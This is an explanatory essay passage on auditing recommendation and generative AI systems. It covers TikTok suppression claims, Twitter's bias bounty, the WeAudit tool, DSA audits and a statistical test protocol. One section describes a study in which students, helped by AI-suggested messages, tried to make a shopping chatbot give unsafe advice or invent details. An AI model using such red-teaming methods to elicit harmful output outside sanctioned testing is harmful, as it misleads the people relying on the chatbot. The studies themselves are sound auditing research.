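The study could not rule out all suppression. Counting keywords does not separate videos that criticise ICE from videos that support it, so TikTok could have hidden some critical videos without changing the total if supportive ones had increased. The totals would also not show suppression of a small number of posts. The researchers had no access to private messages or individual users' feeds. The outage stopped nearly everything, so it would have hidden any selective blocking on the same day.

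In a later audit, *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) looked for a lasting difference in visibility. They followed 67 accounts on opposing sides of three topics: Trump, Israel and Palestine, and immigration enforcement. From 3 to 28 April, they recorded the views of 2,753 videos every hour, producing 556,946 observations.

When the researchers treated every hourly count as an independent observation, they found a gap in view counts between the two sides that chance would produce less than once in 10^140 tries. But a video's total barely changes from one hour to the next, so counting it 100 times adds little information. When they reassigned the accounts to sides at random, which removed any true political difference, the same method still produced a significant gap 95% of the time. When they used one figure per account, the gap disappeared.

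In Ibrahim and Girmay's audit, a randomly chosen pro-Trump account had more views per follower than a randomly chosen anti-Trump account about 54% of the time. With only 31 accounts, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 33% to 75%. The audit therefore found no evidence of suppression but could rule out only a fairly large bias, so their claim to have ruled out "moderate-to-large" effects seems slightly too strong. They had just 11 accounts for immigration enforcement, the subject of many of the January complaints, and drew no conclusion about it.

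Ibrahim and Girmay found that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts got more likes, shares and saves per view than their opponents. They think an unusually engaged audience explains this better than suppression does, but partly concede that some kinds of suppression could also produce this pattern. If TikTok showed a post mainly to the poster's loyal followers, total views would fall but a larger share of viewers would probably react.

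None of this shows that TikTok's recommendations are politically neutral. Dolan (2026), in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*, describes research from New York University Abu Dhabi, where Ibrahim and Girmay also work. It found that TikTok tended to show users more conservative and anti-Democratic videos whatever their initial interests. The research covered a period before the change of ownership and examined what users saw rather than how many views each account received. It was reasonable to suspect political bias in January 2026, but a bias in 2024 would not show that the new owners had started censoring posts.

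### False alarms and denials

The January accusations had negative effects even though the underlying reports were sincere. Many users downloaded alternatives to TikTok, and California began a review that Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California announced investigation into TikTok over alleged censorship* (2026) listed as "under deliberation". People who remember a false alarm may also pay less attention to the next complaint, even if it is right.

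Guinaudeau and colleagues also warn that indiscriminate accusations of political bias can give companies a reason to be biased, an effect they call the "Suspect's Dividend". Suppose an accusation costs a company $10 million in lost business, and favouring the government would earn it $5 million. If people accuse only guilty companies, bias loses money. If they accuse every company, an honest one loses $10 million and a biased one loses only $5 million. The researchers give no example of a company that reasoned this way. The effect would be weaker if proof of bias cost a company more than suspicion did, but somebody would have to be able to obtain that proof.

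Users often can't tell whether they have been shadowbanned, meaning that the visibility of their posts has been reduced without notice. In a US survey cited by Ibrahim and Girmay, people most often diagnosed a shadowban from a drop in engagement, which 44% had relied on. As the earlier LinkedIn tests showed, such a drop can have many causes. But a company's denial is no better as evidence if outsiders cannot check it. Kelley Cotter's 2023 article has such a denial in its title, "Shadowbanning is not a thing", and uses the term "black box gaslighting". Gaslighting means making people doubt what they have correctly perceived, and a company can do this more easily when only its staff can see how the algorithm works.

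A company's bare denial is weak evidence because a guilty company would probably deny the accusation too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a platform is suppressing certain posts. If an innocent company would always deny it and a guilty one would deny it 95% of the time, a denial should lower that person's estimate only to about 19%.

TikTok's explanation for the January failures was much better evidence than a bare denial because it had consequences that researchers could check within days. If a data centre had failed, videos about recipes should have disappeared along with videos about ICE, and they did. TikTok also said that it had not changed its algorithm since the new investors took over. Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) reports that Guinaudeau told NPR that TikTok "can say just about anything" on that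 subject, because outsiders lack the data to verify it.

A regulator's investigation does not always solve this problem. Li and colleagues used New York's freedom of information law to request the data behind the Apple Card finding. They learned that the state had lost the investigation files, and that its remaining records did not indicate applicants' gender. In June 2022, the department agreed to Goldman Sachs's request to keep withholding the bank's records from the public.

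## Joining user tests to systematic audits

Researchers and companies have tried to combine users' wide experience with the records and comparisons that organic audits lack. In one early attempt, in the summer of 2021, Twitter offered cash prizes to outsiders who could find harms in its old cropping tool. It had already begun showing ordinary photos in full.

### Twitter's bias bounty

Twitter called the contest an "algorithmic bias bounty", after the bug bounties that companies use to find security flaws. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) explain that in a bug bounty, a security expert reports a flaw to the company in return for payment and a promise to fix it, and goes public if the company misses a deadline.

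Entrants could run the cropping code themselves and read the saliency scores, which users had not seen in 2020. The judges scored entries on the kind of harm, its severity, the number of people affected and the quality of the argument, so an entry needed more than a striking crop to score well.

Bogdan Kulynych, then a doctoral student at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize. He used image-generating software to create artificial faces, then altered them to raise their saliency scores. The higher-scoring versions tended to have lighter or warmer skin and to look younger, slimmer and more stereotypically feminine.

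Comparing a face with altered versions of itself removed many of the differences, such as clothing and background, that had made the users' tests hard to interpret. But the software often changed several features together, so when a face became both slimmer and lighter, it was impossible to tell how much each change mattered. The faces were also artificial, and a higher score affects a crop only if nothing else in the picture scores higher.

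Users in 2020 had looked mainly at race and gender, so the findings about age and weight broadened the audit. But few of those users could have produced these findings, because the method required programming and familiarity with image-generating models.

### WeAudit, a tool for testing image generators

*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that lets people audit an image generator without programming. Before building it, the researchers watched 11 people aged 18 to 80 test a generator. Ten of them had never used one. All 11 struggled to explain what was harmful about a picture, even when they sensed something was wrong. Seven people who worked on AI products told the researchers they needed an explanation of the harm before they could act on a report.

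WeAudit divides an audit into six activities. Auditors explore by trying prompts, with 50 examples from expert audits for ideas, and inspect the pictures from two prompts side by side. They reflect on whether the pictures could harm anyone, drawing on their own experience. They report problems by answering set questions about what they saw, whom it could harm and why, and what a better result would look like. Other people discuss the report in a forum and verify it by rating how clear and reasonable it is.

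In the main study, 45 students at an American university spent 40 minutes testing the image generator Stable Diffusion with WeAudit, and could then discuss the results online for three weeks. They submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared pictures from different prompts. A student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the pictures for "Indian people", which were of clearly better quality.

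The side-by-side view encourages people to look for a baseline. WeAudit also stores the prompts auditors try and the pictures they get, including those they don't report, so it can supply the denominator that organic audits usually lack.

But two small sets of pictures make a weak comparison. Suppose each prompt produces six pictures, and the generator shows a woman half the time whichever prompt it gets. The two sets will still differ by three or more women about 15% of the time. The students tried an average of five sets of prompts for each report they submitted, and someone who makes five such comparisons has about a 55% chance of finding at least one gap that large.

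The verification step could not catch these false alarms, because nobody reran the prompts. Instead, 84 paid crowd workers read the reports and said whether they understood why the auditor found the output harmful. On average, about 80% did. In a few cases, all the researchers understood the harm but most of the crowd workers did not. The researchers suspect that the auditors in these cases came from groups with few members among the crowd workers.

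The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the problems the students would have found without WeAudit. Ten people who evaluate AI products for a living also read the reports and found them useful, but they were only imagining how they might use the reports and didn't have to fix anything.

### How companies use such reports

In a 2023 study, Deng and colleagues interviewed 12 people at nine companies who had involved users in testing AI products. Users had helped them find problems their own teams had missed, and had given them evidence to use in arguments with colleagues. One interviewee said that complaints from users moved business owners more than numbers and graphs about unfairness did.

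The interviewees found it hard to combine the reports. In ordinary crowd work, such as labelling data, a company might discard the answers of someone who always disagrees with everyone else. In an audit, one interviewee said, "auditor number 39" may be the person who found the real problem. Yet all 12 interviewees said they needed clear figures to persuade managers. When one could offer only "a complex story", a product manager called the story "distracting and counterproductive".

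Auditor number 39, the outlier, can establish an existence claim alone. A comparison claim needs figures, but the company should collect them instead of expecting them from the person who complained.

Eight of the 12 interviewees said that companies would favour some users' complaints over others'. One said, for example, that the concerns of a large group from a major research institute would come before those of a single user from a community college. Half mentioned the risk of bad publicity, and one thought that a user audit report would be "extremely useful if it only goes to us". The interviewees cared about harmful AI and had volunteered to talk about it, so their colleagues may well take users' reports less seriously.

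### Who decides what is harmful

A majority vote can hide an objection that is common among the people most affected. Suppose 100 people rate a generated picture of a religious ceremony, and ten of them belong to that religion. If eight of those ten and nine of the other 90 find the picture degrading, only 17% of all raters object, but 80% of the religion's members do.

Reporting the believers' answers separately solves part of the problem, but Cha argues that it is not enough, because members of the same group disagree about what is harmful and a person's own view can change. Cha wants users to help define harm as well as report errors. A user could mark a chatbot's answer as harmful during a conversation, read how people with similar experiences had described such answers, and accept, reject or rewrite their descriptions. The developer would keep the disagreements visible instead of reducing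 them to a single verdict.

Cha leaves aside slurs and explicit stereotypes, which most people already agree are harmful. For less obvious cases, the proposal would give users a say in what an audit should count, which experts usually decide. But it is still a proposal, and it would make audits harder to compare over time. If complaints about a chatbot fell by half, the chatbot might have improved, or its users might have changed their minds about what to object to.

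### Dividing the work between people and AI

Auditors can also give some of their work to AI. For *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to find failures in a shopping chatbot, such as unsafe advice or invented product details. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI assistance, and about half worked alone first. In the assisted session, one program suggested messages, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted a report. The students decided what to send to the chatbot and what to submit.

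On average, the share of a student's attempts that succeeded rose from 4.0% without AI to 14.2% with it. But the students judged success themselves, and in the assisted session they could see the AI's assessment. Even the messages they wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in that session, compared with 4.4% in the session without AI. They might have learned from the suggestions or become more willing to call an answer a failure. Experts could distinguish between these explanations by judging the conversations without knowing which session they came from, as Park and colleagues recommend for future studies.

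The students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without edits. The AI flagged 89% of the assisted attempts as failures, and when it did, the students chose the same category of failure 96% of the time. But they counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successes, so they did not simply adopt the AI's verdicts.

AI assistance also led students to try more kinds of attack, an average of 3.3 each instead of 2.5. But as a group, the students had tried every kind on the researchers' list without it. Some said that after using the AI's suggestions, they began to write messages in the same style. If thousands of auditors took ideas from one program, a company might receive more reports but fewer independent ideas.

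### AI agents as test accounts

Researchers can also use AI agents in place of users. Giving many agents the same instructions helps keep their behaviour constant, which the women who switched their gender on LinkedIn could not do with their own. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, created 1,120 accounts on X and had GPT-4o run them for 24 days from the US election on 5 November 2024.

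The researchers wrote 14 personas, each with an age, a background and political views, and gave each persona 80 accounts. GPT-4o read the posts in each account's feed and decided, in character, whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. For each persona, 20 randomly chosen accounts kept the original profile. Another 20 had a different age, 20 had a name suggesting a different gender and 20 connected from a different place. GPT-4o's instructions for the persona stayed the same, so any difference between the groups beyond chance should come from how X responded to the profile.

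On average, the profile changes made little difference. Of 18 average effects, two passed the usual 5% threshold, and neither survived a correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also estimated 252 effects, one for each combination of persona, profile change and type of content. About 13 of these would be significant by chance alone, and 26 were. Combined tests suggested that X did respond to the profiles, but in opposite directions for different personas, so the effects cancelled out in the average. With only 20 accounts in each group, the study can't show which of the 26 effects are real.

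The differences between X's two feeds were clearer. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and were 39% more common in the algorithmic one. Right-leaning posts were also 23% more common in the algorithmic feed, while the share of left-leaning posts did not clearly differ. X's ranking could explain these differences, but so could the algorithmic feed's inclusion of posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow.

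This design provides random assignment, a large sample and a complete log. But it loses the main advantage of relying on users, because GPT-4o has no personal experience to draw on and the researchers counted only the types of content they had chosen in advance. The accounts were also all new, and X may treat established accounts differently. Few groups of ordinary users could build such a system.

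### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

Outside auditors also depend on what the law and the platforms allow. Morosini and colleagues cite the American case *Sandvig v. Barr* as permission to break a platform's terms of service for research. They still had to disguise their agents' behaviour, because X could have suspended the accounts.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers the right to request unpublished data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society in the EU. The researchers must belong to a research organisation and have a regulator's approval. Ordinary users can't apply, but they can take a finding to researchers who can. The Act also requires these companies to undergo an independent audit every year.

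*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four of the first audit reports, which covered YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The accounting firms EY and KPMG had followed a standard rooted in financial auditing. It relies on methods such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and checking that controls work at a particular moment. These methods suit a recommendation system, which keeps changing as it learns from new data, less well than a ledger, which stays the same until somebody changes it.

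The Act requires platforms to let users modify their recommendations. EY passed YouTube, reporting that its options influenced what users saw but not by how much. EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical. KPMG admitted that it lacked the evidence to say whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the audit period, and gave TikTok a negative conclusion. An auditor's honesty about the limits of a test could thus count against a platform. The researchers read only the public reports, and the confidential versions may contain more evidence.

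A platform can also obey a rule without achieving its purpose. The Act bans showing minors advertisements based on profiling, but it defines an advertisement as only content that someone pays the platform to promote. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) created three pairs of TikTok accounts for *The DSA's Blind Spot*, matching a minor's account with an adult's account that had the same interests, and collected 7,095 videos over ten days.

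The minors' accounts received few formal adverts, and these showed no sign of profiling. But promotions by influencers and brands, which fall outside the definition, closely matched the minors' interests, especially when the creators had not labelled them as advertising. The match was five to eight times as strong as for the formal adverts that adults saw. Three pairs are too few to show how the figures vary with age or interests, but they do show that TikTok could pass a check on formal adverts while minors still received personalised advertising.

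### Objections to recruiting users

Paying auditors fairly is difficult. All 12 people interviewed in 2023 said that their teams paid users, but reports don't show all the work users do. Some WeAudit students tried many prompts and submitted only a few reports, including ones that company staff found especially valuable. Paying per report leaves the searching unpaid, while paying by the hour may reward people who only pretend to search. In a contest like Twitter's, most entrants earn nothing. Cha adds that the people a system serves badly have to correct it most often, and may have to reveal sensitive facts about themselves to explain what is wrong.

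The people who recognise an insult most easily are often its targets, so recruiting them as auditors exposes them to more insults. The 2023 study compares such auditors with content moderators, who can suffer lasting psychological harm. WeAudit's designers tested their site on students partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities, but they probably missed some of the knowledge they wanted as a result. Auditors who claim only that a problem exists can at least stop after verifying one picture.

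A company that controls the reporting channel may fix a fault quietly, or do nothing while users believe that help is coming. Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing the deadline from bug bounties. A deadline would not change what the company asks people to test. One interviewee pointed out that company-led audits look for mistakes in a product, whereas users might think the product shouldn't exist.

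Too much guidance can also prevent the unexpected discoveries that make user tests valuable. When WeAudit's designers gave people examples in early trials, some tested little beyond them. In the main study, race and gender made up 69% of the labels for affected groups, even though the site pointed out neglected topics. Organisers could reduce this problem by first letting people explore without examples or forms, then introducing a fixed plan once someone has found something worth testing.

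### A protocol for an ordinary group

The Pakistani student's observation about picture quality would suit such a plan. Ten people could test a version of it on a current image generator without seeing any code.

They would begin with a claim specific enough to test: "When a prompt says 'Pakistani' instead of 'Indian', this generator distorts faces at least ten percentage points more often." They would define distortion, for instance as a missing, duplicated or badly misshapen feature, and agree on what would refute the claim, in this case a 95% confidence interval for the difference that lies entirely below ten points. An interval entirely above zero would show that saying "Pakistani" increases distortion, though perhaps by less than they claimed.

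Next, the group fixes the prompts and the number of runs before generating any pictures. Members write 100 everyday scenes, such as "two Pakistani students in a library", and draw 20 at random. They then copy each of the 20, changing only "Pakistani" to "Indian". Ten runs of each version produce 200 pictures per word, which by the usual power calculation gives a good chance of detecting a gap of 15 percentage points. Members may not stop early or add runs in response to the results.

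Every run uses the same model version and settings, and starts in a new session so that earlier requests can't influence it. The group makes the 400 requests in random order, so an update to the generator halfway through should affect both words about equally.

Members log every output, including refusals, errors and dull pictures, along with the exact prompt, the time and the settings. Some services rewrite a prompt before generating a picture, and the log should include the rewritten version if it is visible. Refusals need a separate count, because refusing prompts with one word more often than prompts with the other is also a difference in treatment. The log also makes the test repeatable. Staff responsible for AI safety at online shops told Park and colleagues that they wanted to rerun a successful test after a fix.

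To allow blind labelling, one member then mixes the two sets of pictures, replaces the file names with random numbers and crops each picture to the faces, since a flag or a shop sign could reveal the prompt. Two people who haven't seen the originals separately mark each picture as distorted or not, and a third settles disagreements. At five seconds a picture, this takes each of the two about half an hour. The labellers may still guess the prompt from people's appearance, so the group should ask them to guess it for some of the pictures and report how often they were right. If the question were whether a picture is degrading, the group would need labellers from the communities concerned and should report their answers separately.

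Suppose the labellers find distorted faces in 70 of the 200 "Pakistani" pictures and 40 of the 200 "Indian" ones, a gap of 15 points. Ten pictures of the same scene tell the group less than one picture each of ten scenes, so it works out the gap for each of the 20 scenes and measures how much these gaps vary. If their standard deviation is 20 points, the 95% interval is

15 ± 2.09 × 20/√20 = 15 ± 9.3,

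or about 6 to 24 points. (The 2.09 replaces the usual 1.96 because there are only 20 scenes.) The group can say that "Pakistani" led to more distorted faces than "Indian" in scenes like these, but not that the gap is at least ten points. If the average gap had been zero with the same variation, the interval would have ended just below ten points and refuted the claim.

Whatever the result, the group publishes its plan, dated before the first run, with the prompts, log, pictures, labels and calculations. It then asks strangers to repeat the test and to promise beforehand to post what they find. Some should use the same 20 scenes, to check the group's work. Others should draw 20 new ones from the remaining 80, to see whether the result depends on the first draw. If the strangers find no gap, they should check with the original group whether both used the same model version before deciding that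 someone made a mistake, because the company may have changed the generator between the tests.
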